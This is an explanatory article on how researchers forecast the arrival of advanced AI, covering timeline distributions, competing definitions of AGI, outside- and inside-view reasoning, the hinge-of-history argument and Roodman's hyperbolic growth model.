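# How researchers combine different kinds of evidence to forecast when advanced AI will arrive

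## What does a forecast of advanced AI actually state?

A forecast of advanced AI is an estimate of when artificial intelligence will reach a level of ability it does not yet have, or change the world by some stated amount. AI researchers, economists, professional forecasters and the heads of AI companies all publish such estimates, and governments and investors use them to plan. The milestone they name most often is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that does most economically valuable cognitive work at least as well as people do. There are no past cases of AGI to learn from, so forecasters use indirect evidence, such as economic history, surveys of researchers, estimates of the computing power a human-level system would need, and measurements of what present systems can do.

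Most people see AI forecasts as single dates, and the dates conflict. In October 2026 Demis Hassabis, who founded the lab that became Google DeepMind, expected AGI within two to three years, according to The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026). A few months earlier, the median expert on a standing panel had given 2050, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The gap comes partly from real disagreement and partly from what each date leaves out.

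### Reading a distribution over years

A *timeline* is a probability distribution over the years in which a stated milestone might arrive. For example, a forecaster might give a 10% chance that a milestone arrives by the end of 2029, 50% by the end of 2036 and 90% by the end of 2070. Her *median* is 2036, because she thinks the milestone is as likely as not to arrive by the end of that year. The remaining 10% covers all later years and the possibility that the milestone never arrives. Her 80% interval runs from the 10% year to the 90% year, a span of 41 years.

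Her median is seven years after the 10% year and 34 years before the 90% year. Most published timelines are similarly stretched toward later dates, because a milestone that hasn't happened yet can't arrive before today, but obstacles can delay it for decades. If 2029 ended without the milestone, that would be only weak evidence against her forecast, since she gave that outcome a 90% chance. Even with no other news, though, her median would move slightly later. Of every 100 futures in her forecast, the ten in which the milestone arrives by the end of 2029 would be ruled out, and the median of the remaining 90 falls after 2036.

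Real forecasts take much the same form. The *AI Futures Model* (2025) comes from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*. In it, the forecaster Eli Lifland gave a 10% chance that AI would fully automate coding by mid-2027, a 50% chance by mid-2032 and a 90% chance by 2085. By spring 2026 he had moved his 50% date earlier, to mid-2030, according to the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

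In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord discusses a similar curve from Lifland's colleague Daniel Kokotajlo, for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The likeliest single year (the *mode*) is 2028, but Kokotajlo gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% interval ran from 2027 to past 2050. Ord argues that no single number sums this up. People who are told "four years" hear three to five, he says, when Kokotajlo meant a 10% chance of a year or less and another 10% chance of more than twenty-five. Ord suspects that much of the disagreement over timelines comes from people describing different parts of one curve. Someone who stresses that AI could transform the world within a few years and someone who says ten to twenty years is likelier are both right on Ord's own distribution, which has a median of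 2038 and an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years.

Survey researchers have to build the curve from a few answers. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, asked each respondent for three pairs of a year and a probability, fitted a smooth curve (a gamma distribution) to each person's three points, and then averaged the curves. The median that people usually quote from such a survey is the year when the averaged curve reaches 50%, which may be a year that few respondents named.

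Many forecasts also carry a condition. Suppose the invented forecaster had given her median year "if it happens before 2100". She would discard every future in which the milestone comes later or never, then find the median of the rest. If 94 of her hundred futures reach the milestone before 2100, the median is the year by which 47 of them have reached it. That is slightly before 2036, so the condition hardly changes her forecast.

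The expert panel's dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, and removing that assumption changes the forecast considerably. The median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI arrives before 2100 and, if it does, a 50% chance that it arrives by 2050. Without the condition, the chance by 2050 is roughly 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. The same multiplication turns the panel's conditional 75% by 2065 into 60%, so the unconditional median lies somewhere between 2050 and 2065. These figures are approximate, because the medians of two separate questions need not multiply exactly. The Forecasting Research Institute's heading for the result omits the condition.

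Other conditions are easier to miss. Grace and colleagues told respondents to assume that science continues without major negative disruption. In its second-quarter 2026 update, the AI Futures Project said its dates assume development as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it. Its earlier notes had implied the opposite, though some of its forecasters were already making the new assumption. Anyone who expects regulation or a long pause would therefore expect later dates.

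### What is supposed to arrive

AGI is the most loosely defined of the common forecasting targets. OpenAI's charter defines it by performance on "most economically valuable work". In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) point out that this leaves open which tasks count and how many make "most". Language models largely drafted their paper, a RAND review of the field, and human researchers checked it. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind plan for a system that matches or exceeds the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. Hassabis's standard for AGI is the full range of human cognitive abilities, and he has proposed testing whether a system trained only on what people knew by 1911 can derive general relativity.

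The expert panel's definition is the most exact of these. It requires a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the job's useful non-physical tasks. The system must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labor, so a system could meet OpenAI's definition but still fail this one just because it costs too much to run.

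Some forecasts of AGI don't define it. The *State of AI Report 2026*, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, ends its list of predictions with "AGI 2027" but doesn't say what would count as AGI. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (roughly, "can anyone grade the AGI 2027 prediction?"), asks how anyone will judge a year later whether the prediction was right. The AI Futures Project has mostly replaced the term with narrower milestones. Its main one is the *automated coder*, which is AI so useful for coding that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it. This is a demanding standard, but it covers only coding. An automated coder might still choose poor experiments, so a forecast date for it is not a date for AGI.

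Forecasters define *transformative AI* by its effects. Holden Karnofsky proposed the term in 2016 for AI that causes a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Later forecasters have often quantified this, for example as a tenfold acceleration of economic growth. The term's meaning has since drifted. In Ord's looser version, published by Forethought, the AI is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress and would be powerful enough to take over the world if it were misaligned (pursuing aims its makers did not intend).

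Surveys of AI researchers mostly use two further targets. *High-level machine intelligence* (HLMI), as Grace and colleagues define it, exists once machines working without human help can outdo people at every task and cost less. *Full automation of labor* applies the same test to occupations, and is reached when someone could build machines to do any job better and more cheaply than people. Although the two sound nearly identical, respondents gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving by 2047 and full automation a 50% chance by 2116, 69 years later. Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom had earlier used the name HLMI for machines that do *most* professions as well as a *typical* human, which is a much easier standard to meet.

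### Existing, in use, and changing society

Sarma and colleagues separate three events that people conflate when they talk about AI "arriving". First, a system with the capability exists, probably inside the company that built it. Later, companies and the public use it widely in products and everyday work. Later still, it measurably changes productivity, employment, national security or the balance of power between states.

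The gaps between these stages can be long. American factories began to install electric power two to four decades before productivity rose across the manufacturing sector. AI may take less time, because companies can distribute software through the cloud almost at once (ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its launch), and a capable enough system might help with its own rollout. Forecasters disagree about how far the electrical precedent applies.

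Each target falls at a different point in this sequence. The survey question on HLMI includes the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption", which places HLMI at the first stage. It may come even earlier, because for the narrower tasks in the same survey, "feasible" meant that one of the best-resourced labs could build the system in under a year if it chose to, whether or not any lab had. The expert panel's AGI has to be on sale, which puts it near the second stage, and Karnofsky's transformative AI belongs to the third.

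An AI researcher and a labor economist can expect the same events and still give different dates for advanced AI. In an example from Sarma and colleagues, both expect a lab to have AGI in 2030, companies to then spend years rebuilding their operations around it, and no large effect on jobs until 2045. Asked when advanced AI is coming, the researcher answers 2030 and the economist answers 2045. If the lag were as long as electrification's, the economist would answer 2050 at the earliest and perhaps 2070, though the two would still expect the same events.

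This does not explain every disagreement. Sarma and colleagues find that people with similar training, in the same organizations and looking at the same data, reach very different dates. Hassabis and the expert panel probably also disagree in substance. The panel adds requirements on price and commercial release, and a majority of panelists must agree that AGI exists. But Hassabis's standard is also demanding, and the panel's extra requirements do not seem enough to explain a twenty-year difference.

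### The outside view and the inside view

Forecasters who agree on the target can still disagree about how to estimate its date. In *Beware the ‘inside view’*, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman explains the main division with an unflattering story about himself. He had assembled a team in Israel to write a high-school curriculum and textbook on judgment and decision making. An earlier account by Kahneman and Dan Lovallo, excerpted in *Kahneman's Planning Anecdote*, dates the story to 1976. After about a year of Friday meetings, the team had a detailed outline, a couple of chapters and some trial lessons. Kahneman asked everyone to write down, privately, how long it would take to submit a finished draft. Their estimates ranged from one and a half to two and a half years.

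He then asked Seymour Fox, the team's expert on curriculum development, how similar teams had fared from the same point. Fox said that about 40% had never finished and that the rest, as far as he could recall, had taken between seven and ten years. He rated this team slightly worse than those. Fox had known all this when he wrote down his own guess, yet it fell within the same optimistic range as everyone else's. The team carried on and finished the book eight years later. By then the ministry had lost its enthusiasm, and nobody ever used the book.

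The team made its written guesses from the *inside view*, projecting forward from its own plan and its pace so far. Fox's second answer came from the *outside view*, which means setting aside most details of a case and looking at how similar cases turned out. Those similar cases are the *reference class*. Kahneman calls the accuracy of Fox's figures a fluke. His argument for the outside view rests on general grounds and assumes that the forecaster has chosen the reference class properly.

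That proviso matters a lot for AI, because a forecaster could treat AGI as one more general-purpose technology, like electricity, or as one more research goal that enthusiasts believed was close, and the two classes suggest different dates. The inside view has the same problem the team had, since a detailed model of AI progress leaves out whatever its builder failed to foresee. Partly for that reason, Lifland set his own median later than his model's output.

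A forecaster can also use the two views in sequence. A *prior* is the probability a forecaster holds before considering a particular piece of evidence, and it can come from a reference class. In Kahneman's example, you have to guess the height of a woman in New York City. You start from the average for women in the city, then guess higher when you learn that her son is the starting center of his high-school basketball team.

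Inside-view models of AI project some quantity forward, and many use *training compute*, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. The unit is the *FLOP*, one floating-point operation, such as a single addition or multiplication of two numbers with decimal points. FLOP/s is a measure of speed, the number of these operations performed per second. A machine that performs 10^15 operations per second and trains a model for 10^7 seconds, a little under four months, uses 10^22 FLOP.

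## How are the lines of evidence arranged?

Anyone who projects training compute needs to know about chips and their prices. Other ways of forecasting when advanced AI will arrive require knowledge of neuroscience, growth economics, history or the philosophy of probability. Karnofsky pointed out in *AI Timelines* (2021) that no obvious job or credential makes someone an expert on the whole question. Forecasters therefore have to borrow results from fields they don't know well.

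Maas (2023) sorts these results in *Advanced AI governance*, as part of a much larger literature review for the Institute for Law & AI. He extends a framework by Karnofsky and points to Luke Muehlhauser's 2015 survey of the subject. He lists sources without endorsing them and estimates that the review captures at best about 70% of the work on many of its topics. For more on timelines alone, he refers readers to a 2023 review by the research group Epoch.

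Maas orders his list from abstract arguments to concrete measurements, and also from the outside view to the inside view. He says the order is not a ranking by strength.

### Maas's three groups

The outside-view group comes first and opens with philosophical arguments, including *anthropic* ones, which reason from the fact that we exist now rather than at another time. If one century will be the most important in human history because transformative technologies arrive in it, the chance that it is ours seems small before anyone looks at the details.

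The next line of evidence is growth trends. Some researchers ask whether long-run economic history points to explosive growth this century, which Karnofsky defines as the world economy growing by more than 30% a year. Others study how fast new technologies have appeared, or what has delayed inventions and slowed their spread.

Maas then turns to the effort people have put into AI. A forecaster can take a few basic facts, such as how long researchers have been trying and with what resources, and compare them with how long other fields took to reach their goals. This gives a *semi-informative prior*, which uses very little information about AI. The outside-view group ends with the track record of past predictions about technology in general and AI in particular. Researchers use it to find out how often forecasters have been too optimistic or too pessimistic.

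Maas puts human judgment in the middle of the list. Specialists give their forecasts in surveys or through the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and see a summary of the group's answers between rounds. Generalists make predictions on platforms such as Metaculus and in forecasting competitions. Maas groups financial markets with the generalists because both pool information from many people. The market evidence he cites is the real interest rate, the interest rate minus expected inflation.

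The inside-view models come last. Some estimate how much computation it would take to train a transformative system, then work out when developers could afford it. The *biological anchors* approach bases its estimate on the human brain. The *direct approach* uses *scaling laws*, fitted formulas for how a model's prediction error falls as its developers add computation, data and parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model). Finally, some researchers look at what current systems can do. They debate how much a breakthrough means for later progress, or try to measure how general the systems are.

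| Group | Line of evidence | Input | Method | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside view | Philosophical arguments | Humanity's place in history | Treat this century as one among many | A starting probability for this century |
| Outside view | Growth trends | Long-run records of output and invention | Extend the trend, or look for past delays | Dates or probabilities for explosive growth |
| Outside view | Past effort | Years, researchers and computation spent on AI | Compare with other research fields | A probability of success by a given year |
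| Outside view | Track record | Old predictions and their outcomes | Count the errors and note their direction | A correction to other forecasts |
| Judgment | Experts | Specialists' opinions | Survey or Delphi rounds | A distribution over years |
| Judgment | Forecasters | Generalists' predictions | Combine them on a platform or in a competition | A median date or a probability |
| Judgment | Markets | Real interest rates | Infer what investors expect | Evidence for or against early dates |
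| Inside view | Resource requirements | Computation needed, and trends in its cost and supply | Find when supply meets the need | A distribution over years |
| Inside view | Measured capabilities | Results from current systems | Interpret them or extend the trend | A date for a stated ability, or a judgment of how close it is |

Only some of these outputs are timelines. The track record of old predictions, for instance, gives no date for AGI, so researchers can only use it to adjust an existing forecast. If past forecasters were mostly too early, that is a reason to move the forecast later.

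### Two scales in one list

The scale from abstract to concrete describes the evidence a forecaster starts with, such as an argument about typical centuries or a test score. The scale from outside to inside view describes how she uses that evidence. She may compare AI with similar cases or model the causes of AI progress. The two scales match at the top of Maas's list, where the argument about the most important century is abstract and uses no details about AI, but they match much less well further down.

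Bond yields, for example, are concrete data that anyone can look up. People who expect advanced AI to make them far richer or kill them soon have less reason to save, so borrowers would have to offer them higher real interest rates. According to an argument that Maas cites, rates are too low for investors to hold such expectations. If markets are efficient, meaning that prices already reflect what investors know, then investors as a group do not expect advanced AI soon. This inference needs a theory of why people save, but no model of how anyone would build AI, so it falls toward the outside end. It isn't reference-class forecasting, though, because there are no earlier cases in which the approach of AGI moved bond prices.

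Extending a trend on a *benchmark*, a standard test for AI systems, raises a different problem. A forecaster plots scores against release dates, draws a line through them and reads off the year when the line reaches some target. The scores are concrete measurements of AI systems themselves, so they belong with the measured capabilities at the inside-view end. But the line doesn't model why scores have risen, so the forecaster gets no warning if those reasons stop applying. Maas counts the same arithmetic, applied to world economic output, as an outside-view analysis.

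The definition that Maas quotes from Kahneman and Lovallo makes this harder, because it puts "extrapolating current trends" under the *inside* view. The two uses are compatible if the label depends on whether the trend is in the case being forecast or in something broader. Kahneman's curriculum team projected its own pace, while world output is a trend in something much larger than AI research. On this reading, a benchmark trend is inside-view evidence because it concerns AI's own progress, even when the forecaster doesn't know what is driving it.

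An expert's answer can fall anywhere on the outside-to-inside scale. Seymour Fox, for instance, gave Kahneman one estimate from each view. An AI researcher answering a survey might rely on a detailed picture of what current methods lack, a general sense that research takes longer than people hope, or what her colleagues think. Readers can't tell from the survey's median year how the respondents arrived at their answers. Maas warns of "deference cycles", in which a few people's opinions shape those of many others, and the result looks like independent agreement.

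Some of Maas's other placements are awkward too. He puts endogenous growth theory in the outside-view group, yet it is a causal model, although an abstract one, that explains growth by causes within the economy, such as research that makes further research more productive. He puts biological anchors in the inside-view group, but it depends on an estimate of how much computation matches the human brain, which nobody can measure directly. The dates and outcomes of old predictions are recorded, yet these predictions appear much earlier in the list. A line's position is therefore a poor guide to how much data supports it.

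### The dispute over the term "outside view"

Some forecasters think the outside-to-inside scale is confused. In *Taboo “Outside View”*, Kokotajlo (2021) recommended that people stop using the terms “outside view” and “inside view”. Two years earlier, he had urged forecasters to use the outside view far more than came naturally. He changed his mind after noticing how many different things people, including himself, meant by it.

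Kokotajlo listed the ways he remembered people using "outside view" in hundreds of conversations. The list included reference-class forecasting and extending a trend, but also averaging several methods by intuition, adjusting an estimate to offset a bias, deferring to expert surveys or markets, and doubting a claim because it sounded like science fiction. His list for "inside view" was just as mixed, and included both detailed causal models and trusting a few well-chosen people. Ajeya Cotra's biological anchors model was on both lists. Kokotajlo explained that it looks like an inside view compared with a projection of economic output, but like an outside view compared with simply trusting Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic.

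Kokotajlo's main objection was that calling a method an "outside view" makes it seem better supported than it is. The original finding was that people can correct their biases by using reference classes. Suppose a forecaster doubles her estimate because she thinks projects usually run late. Unless she has looked at past cases, the factor of two comes from intuition. Her correction might still be sensible, but the evidence for reference classes doesn't support it. Kokotajlo guessed that only about 20% of uses of "outside view" involved a reference class.

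Kokotajlo also rejected a procedure he had once followed himself, in which a forecaster uses some outside-view methods, adds inside-view ones if she feels expert enough, and weights the results by intuition. He denied that this was the advice of Philip Tetlock, the psychologist known for his research on forecasting tournaments. Maas, citing Tetlock, describes a procedure that sounds similar but has a definite order, in which the forecaster takes the outside view first and then modifies the conclusion using the inside view.

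The difficulty is worse for AI. Kokotajlo argued that the outside view would work much better if there were many past AGI "takeoffs" (rapid climbs in AI abilities) to count. He was responding to someone who had told him that, because no one has ever seen a takeoff, any attempt to understand one has to rely on the outside view. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky added that people often say "reference class" when they only have an analogy. A real reference class needs a larger sample and a closer match. His test was whether the new case differs from the old ones more than they differ from each other. AGI arguably does differ that much from other general-purpose technologies, because neither electricity nor the steam engine could do research.

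Kokotajlo wanted forecasters to name the method they were using, for instance by saying "I'm deferring to the markets" or "I'm extending this trend", but he did not want them to give up any of the methods.

A LessWrong reviewer, apparently Alex Altair, thought Kokotajlo's proposal to taboo the term "outside view" went too far. The reviewer thought many of Kokotajlo's examples used the term correctly, and found the distinction between inside and outside views very helpful in practice. The reviewer argued that people also misuse "truth", "entropy" and "capitalism", but nobody concludes that those words should be dropped, and that tabooing a word, in the community's original sense, meant doing without it for a while to remember what it was for. The reviewer only wanted people to consider a more specific term before saying "outside view", and to ask what others mean by it.

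Kokotajlo called this version very sensible but stood by his own. He replied that a shorthand is worth having if it picks out a natural category and people share an understanding of it, but he doubted that either condition held. He thought the disagreement depended on whether his advice helped or harmed actual conversations. One commenter reported that citing the post had immediately improved a discussion, while the reviewer remembered it mostly doing harm. Nobody had counted how often each happened, and Kokotajlo suggested that a poll would be the ideal way to find out.

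Another commenter agreed that the term "outside view" can make an argument sound stronger than it is. The commenter's example was economist Robin Hanson's model, which treats agriculture, industry and AI as successive transitions and so is based on only two completed cases. But the commenter kept both terms and defined them more simply, using "outside view" for reasoning from patterns and "inside view" for reasoning from mechanisms, and considered neither automatically better.

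Maas's grouping works fairly well on that reading. Most of his outside-view lines of evidence rely on patterns, although endogenous growth theory would have to move to the other end. If "outside view" meant only reference-class forecasting, the group would still include the comparison of AI with other research fields and the track record of predictions, but not the extrapolation of world output.

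### Arrangements by purpose and by method

Karnofsky had sorted a shorter list of six items by how a reader should use them. He used expert surveys and biological anchors as direct estimates of the probability of transformative AI. He called the other four "angles on the burden of proof" because they help a reader decide how much evidence to demand before believing that transformative AI could arrive this century. These four were the low odds that any given century is the most important one, the effort spent so far, the prospects for explosive growth, and the history of AI hype.

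Evidence from past effort also yields explicit probabilities, so Karnofsky could have grouped it with the direct estimates. He drew a looser lesson from it: AI research has a short history and fast-rising investment, and nobody should be too surprised if it succeeds soon. Many of the reports behind his table came from Open Philanthropy, the grantmaking organization he then co-led. Several lines of evidence that look separate in his arrangement, and in Maas's extension of it, therefore share an institutional source.

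Forecasters in other fields commonly divide their methods into statistical ones, which use past data, and judgmental ones, which use people's opinions. *A Holistic Framework for Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, 2019) starts from this division. Statistical methods do badly when there is little historical data, so forecasters of new technologies often rely on judgment instead. Of the eleven AI forecasting studies that Gruetzemacher tabulated, five were surveys and only one was an extrapolation.

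Dividing the evidence into statistical and judgmental methods produces different groups from Maas's. Projections of world output and of computing costs are far apart in his list, but both are statistical. Surveys and prediction platforms remain together as judgmental methods. The argument about the most important century does not clearly fit either class.

In his thesis, *Forecasting Transformative AI*, Gruetzemacher drew on a survey, interviews, the Delphi method and *bibliometric analysis*, which looks for patterns in publications and citations. His main aim was to make the methods work together. He thought a forecast should not consist only of dates, and proposed mapping the paths that AI development might take. The map is a *directed graph*, a set of points joined by arrows, in which the points stand for possible future technologies. His own technique, *judgmental distillation mapping*,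 handles between 6 and 30 such scenarios and is meant for complex cases that need probabilities. The map is then used in strategic planning and in the next round of forecasting.

Maas's list has no such instructions for joining one line of evidence to another. But Gruetzemacher's technique takes a lot of resources and needs a diverse group of experts. The map also depends on those experts' judgment, so anyone who distrusts surveys of AI researchers has some reason to distrust the map too.

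## What can philosophy and economic history say about the date?

The most abstract evidence on Maas's list relies on no AI experts and almost no facts about AI. It starts from the suspicion that our century is unlikely to be the most important one. This matters for timelines because people who expect transformative AI within decades often also say it will determine how the rest of the future goes.

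### The odds against any one century

In *Are we living at the hinge of history?* (2020), the philosopher William MacAskill turns this suspicion into an argument. The phrase "hinge of history" comes from Derek Parfit, who thought the next few centuries would be humanity's most dangerous and decisive period. MacAskill asks whether people alive today are among the most influential who will ever live. He measures how influential a time is by how much good someone could expect to do by spending a fixed amount of resources then instead of investing them for later.

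He starts from the *self-sampling assumption*, under which you treat yourself, before looking at any evidence, as a random draw from everyone who ever lives. For example, if you live in Scotland, your chance of being one of its 100 funniest people is 100 in 5.4 million. The Earth should stay habitable for roughly a billion years, so even a population of one billion per century would leave 10,000 trillion people still to be born, and far more if humanity settles other stars. Even if only a hundred trillion people are still to come, your chance of being among the million most influential is one in 100 million.

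A billion years contains 10 million centuries. If exactly one of them is the most important, and each is equally likely to be that one, the chance that it is this century is 1 in 10 million. More generally, with N centuries, the chance is 1/N.

A forecaster can still reach a high probability from there if her evidence is strong enough. The usual measure of strength is the *Bayes factor*, which is how many times more likely the evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. Multiplying the prior odds by the Bayes factor gives the new odds. To get from 1 in 10 million to 10%, she would need a Bayes factor of about 1.1 million. According to MacAskill, a randomized trial that just reaches the usual threshold for statistical significance has a Bayes factor of around 3, and 100 counts as decisive. The case that we live at the hinge of history consists of informal arguments that few outsiders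 have tested, and he can't see how they could have a Bayes factor in the millions. He thinks people who accept that case should suspect their own reasoning, just as you would suspect that a pack of cards hadn't been shuffled if you dealt it and the cards came out in perfect order.

MacAskill also argues from past trends. An educated European in 1600 believed in werewolves and in witches who could summon storms, and could have done nothing about an asteroid, and so would have done more good by passing money on to us. If knowledge keeps improving, our descendants will be better placed than we are. Mogensen (2022), in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, criticizes both arguments and finds unresolved ambiguities in MacAskill's definition of influence.

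Toby Ord objected to giving every century an equal chance and, as MacAskill reports it, proposed a *Jeffreys prior* instead. This approach assumes that a decisive event has some fixed but unknown chance of happening in each century. After n centuries without the event, the prior gives the next century a chance of 1/(2n + 2). If the count starts with farming, about 100 centuries ago, this century's chance is 1 in 202, or about 0.5%. That is roughly 50,000 times higher than 1 in 10 million, and a Bayes factor of 22 would raise it to 10%.

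MacAskill calls the proposal a red herring. He objects that the answer depends heavily on the reference class. In the example above, starting the count with industrialization, two centuries ago, raises the chance to 1 in 6, while starting it with our species, about 3,000 centuries ago, lowers it to 1 in 6,002. He also objects that the prior would have made it very likely that the most influential people lived in the past. A forecaster using it at the dawn of farming would have given a 94% chance that the decisive event would happen within the next hundred centuries. MacAskill agrees that people early in history may have more influence, but he wants specific reasons for thinking so rather than a prior that assumes it.

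### Is this century already unusual?

Karnofsky thinks there are many reasons to see this century as special, even before considering the details of AI. He describes the present as a remarkable and unstable time. He also admits that claiming to live in the most important century resembles self-delusion, and says he has felt that worry himself. He treats it as a reason to search hard for a flaw in the claim, but not to dismiss it.

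MacAskill finds the speed of economic growth the strongest reason, an argument he credits to Robin Hanson. The world economy grows by around 3.5% a year. If it grew by only 2% a year for 10,000 years, there would be 10^19 times today's entire world output for every atom in the galaxy. Growth this fast must therefore be limited to a short period of history, and we live in it. New technologies also arrive faster during such a period, so a decisive one is more likely to appear then.

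MacAskill says that if you think there is a 10% chance that the most influential time falls in a period of unusually fast growth, you should give at least a 10% chance that it falls in the roughly 10,000-year period we live in. Spreading that 10% evenly over 100 centuries gives this century a 0.1% chance, ten thousand times its chance under the uniform prior. He also grants that humanity is still small and confined to one planet, so a single group can affect everyone. But people will probably still live under both conditions in 2200, and perhaps for thousands of years after that. MacAskill concludes that the most influential people may well live within the next few thousand years, but that this gives no strong reason to think they are alive now.

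A forecaster can't get a specific year from these arguments. The uniform prior would put the median about 500 million years away, which is absurd as a timeline. The argument from growth shortens the range to thousands of years, which is still far too wide to distinguish 2035 from 2095.

Transformative AI also doesn't have to be the hinge of history. Farming and industry transformed the world, but few people claim that either settled the entire future. Someone could fully accept MacAskill's prior and still expect transformative AI in 2032, as long as she expects it to be another revolution of that kind. The prior is hard to combine with a view that MacAskill associates with the philosopher Nick Bostrom and with Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which the first superintelligent system determines everything that follows. On that view, the arrival of superintelligence is the hinge, so an early arrival is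 as improbable as an early hinge. The prior therefore bears more on how decisive AI will be than on when it will arrive.

### A growth curve with an end date

Economic history does produce dates. *Gross world product* (GWP) is the value of everything the world economy produces in a year. David Roodman, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, compiled estimates of it going back beyond 10,000 BCE. His figure for 10,000 BCE is $1.6 billion in 1990 dollars, based on 4 million people each earning a subsistence income of $400. By 2019 GWP was about $74 trillion, twice its level in 2000. The earliest doublings probably took thousands of years. Exponential growth fits this record badly because its doubling time is fixed.

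Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, built his model around a different equation:

dY/dt = sY^(1+B)

Here Y is output, dY/dt is how fast it is rising, and s and B are constants. Dividing both sides by Y gives the growth rate, g = sY^B. If B is zero, the growth rate is always s and output grows exponentially, but if B is above zero, the growth rate rises as output does. Roodman's preferred estimate of B is 0.552, so each doubling of output multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.552, or about 1.47.

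Each doubling therefore takes only 68% as long as the one before. If growth starts at 3% a year, the first doubling takes 19 years, the next 13, then 9, 6 and 4. The doublings never stop, but the times add up to only 60 years, just as 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 and so on adds up to 1. After 60 years output has doubled infinitely many times. Solving the equation gives the same result in one step:

time left = 1/(B × current growth rate) = 1/(0.552 × 0.03) ≈ 60 years

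Roodman's data end in 2019, when growth was 2.9%. Sixty years from then is 2079, but his published median is 2047. The dates differ because his model calculates growth from the size of the economy, using a relationship fitted to 12,000 years of data, instead of starting from the current growth rate. For an economy the size of 2019's, the fitted formula gives growth of about 7%, more than twice the real figure. At that rate only 25 years are left, which gives 2044, close to the median from the full model with its random shocks. Growth takes 35 years to rise from 3% to 7% in the equation, so starting at 7% makes the date 35 years earlier.

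Infinite output is impossible, so a more useful target is growth of 30% a year, the usual threshold for explosive growth. In the equation, growth reaches that rate six years before output becomes infinite.

| Growth rate in 2019 | Years to infinite output | Year of infinite output | Year growth reaches 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 91 | 2110 | 2104 |
| 3% | 60 | 2079 | 2073 |
| 4% | 45 | 2064 | 2058 |
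| 7.1% (from the fitted formula) | 25 | 2044 | 2038 |

The full model allows for wars, plagues and lucky inventions by adding a random shock at every moment. The economy took off by 3000 BCE in one simulated history, and in others it still hadn't by 5000 CE. Starting from 2019, the model gave a chance of about 1 in 10^69 that the explosion would never happen, although Roodman had hoped that randomness would make it avoidable. His 95% range for the date is 2031 to 2063, and other choices of data gave medians from 2041 to 2073.

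### Ancient figures and recent misses

Nobody measured world output in 5000 BCE, so Roodman relied on estimates. Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, whose population figures he used, joked that they had "not often" pulled numbers out of the sky. Published estimates of ancient populations rarely differ by more than 30%, but this agreement is weak evidence of accuracy because the scholars copied and adjusted one another's figures. For most dates before 1500, Roodman had to assume that income per person rose and fell with population, but in Europe after the Black Death, income per person probably rose as population fell. About two-thirds of the points in his preferred series come from before 1800, so weak data strongly influence the curve.

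He tested how much this matters by shrinking the old figures, the oldest by a factor of about 2.7 and recent ones hardly at all. This moved the median from 2047 to 2050. Raising the old figures by the same factors instead moved it to 2043. Consistently overestimating or underestimating the ancient economy would therefore make little difference. The tests give less reason to dismiss errors that vary from one period to another, because each test moved all the figures in the same direction.

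The poor fit to recent history is a bigger problem. When the model is fitted only to data from before 1820, actual output in 1820 falls at the 95th percentile of its predictions. Since 1960, growth has not sped up as much as the model implies. Roodman reports both misses himself. The model also requires its errors to be independent, but a statistical test confirms that they come in runs.

The slow recent growth also keeps pushing back the predicted date of the explosion. When Roodman stopped his preferred series at 2000, the median date was 2031. Adding the next 19 years of data moves it 16 years later, to 2047.

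An earlier forecast of this kind has already failed. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted the same equation to world population and calculated that the population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. They probably meant the exact date as a joke. Population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and had halved by the time Roodman described the forecast in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020).

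The choice of equation also changes the date, and some equations give no end date at all. Robin Hanson explained similar data as a series of separate exponential phases, each much faster than the last, and suggested that output in the next phase would double within days. The demographer Ronald Lee used equations in which growth can keep accelerating but output never becomes infinite.

Roodman doesn't believe output will become infinite either. He takes the prediction as a sign that the world economy is less stable than its steady recent growth suggests. In one of his simulations, where growth uses up natural resources, output shoots up and then collapses. He thinks that if the long-run pattern continues, there will be another economic explosion of some kind, and that AI is its most plausible cause.

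### What AI would have to change

Roodman explains the long acceleration as a feedback loop in which economies invest their output in whatever produces it. He imagines an economy with one unit each of labor, capital, skills and technology that produces one unit of output a year. Doubling the first three doubles output, as adding a second copy of the economy would. Doubling technology as well makes everything twice as productive, so output quadruples. The next generation then has four times as much to invest, which triples each input and raises output ninefold, from 4 to 36. Technology drives the acceleration because any number of people can use an idea at once.

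Robert Solow's standard growth model from the 1950s does not produce such an explosion, because it assumes that technology improves at a fixed rate for reasons outside the model. Endogenous growth theory drops that assumption. But output per person in the richest countries has grown at a nearly constant rate for about 150 years, so a theory of ever-faster growth has to explain why the acceleration stopped.

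*Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021) combined endogenous growth theory with the *demographic transition*, the change to smaller families as countries grow richer. For most of the last 10,000 years, more output meant more food, which supported more people, who had more ideas and produced more output. From the late 19th century, families had fewer children as they grew richer, so extra output no longer produced extra people. Each further advance also took more research than the last. A growing number of researchers could then keep growth steady but not accelerate it.

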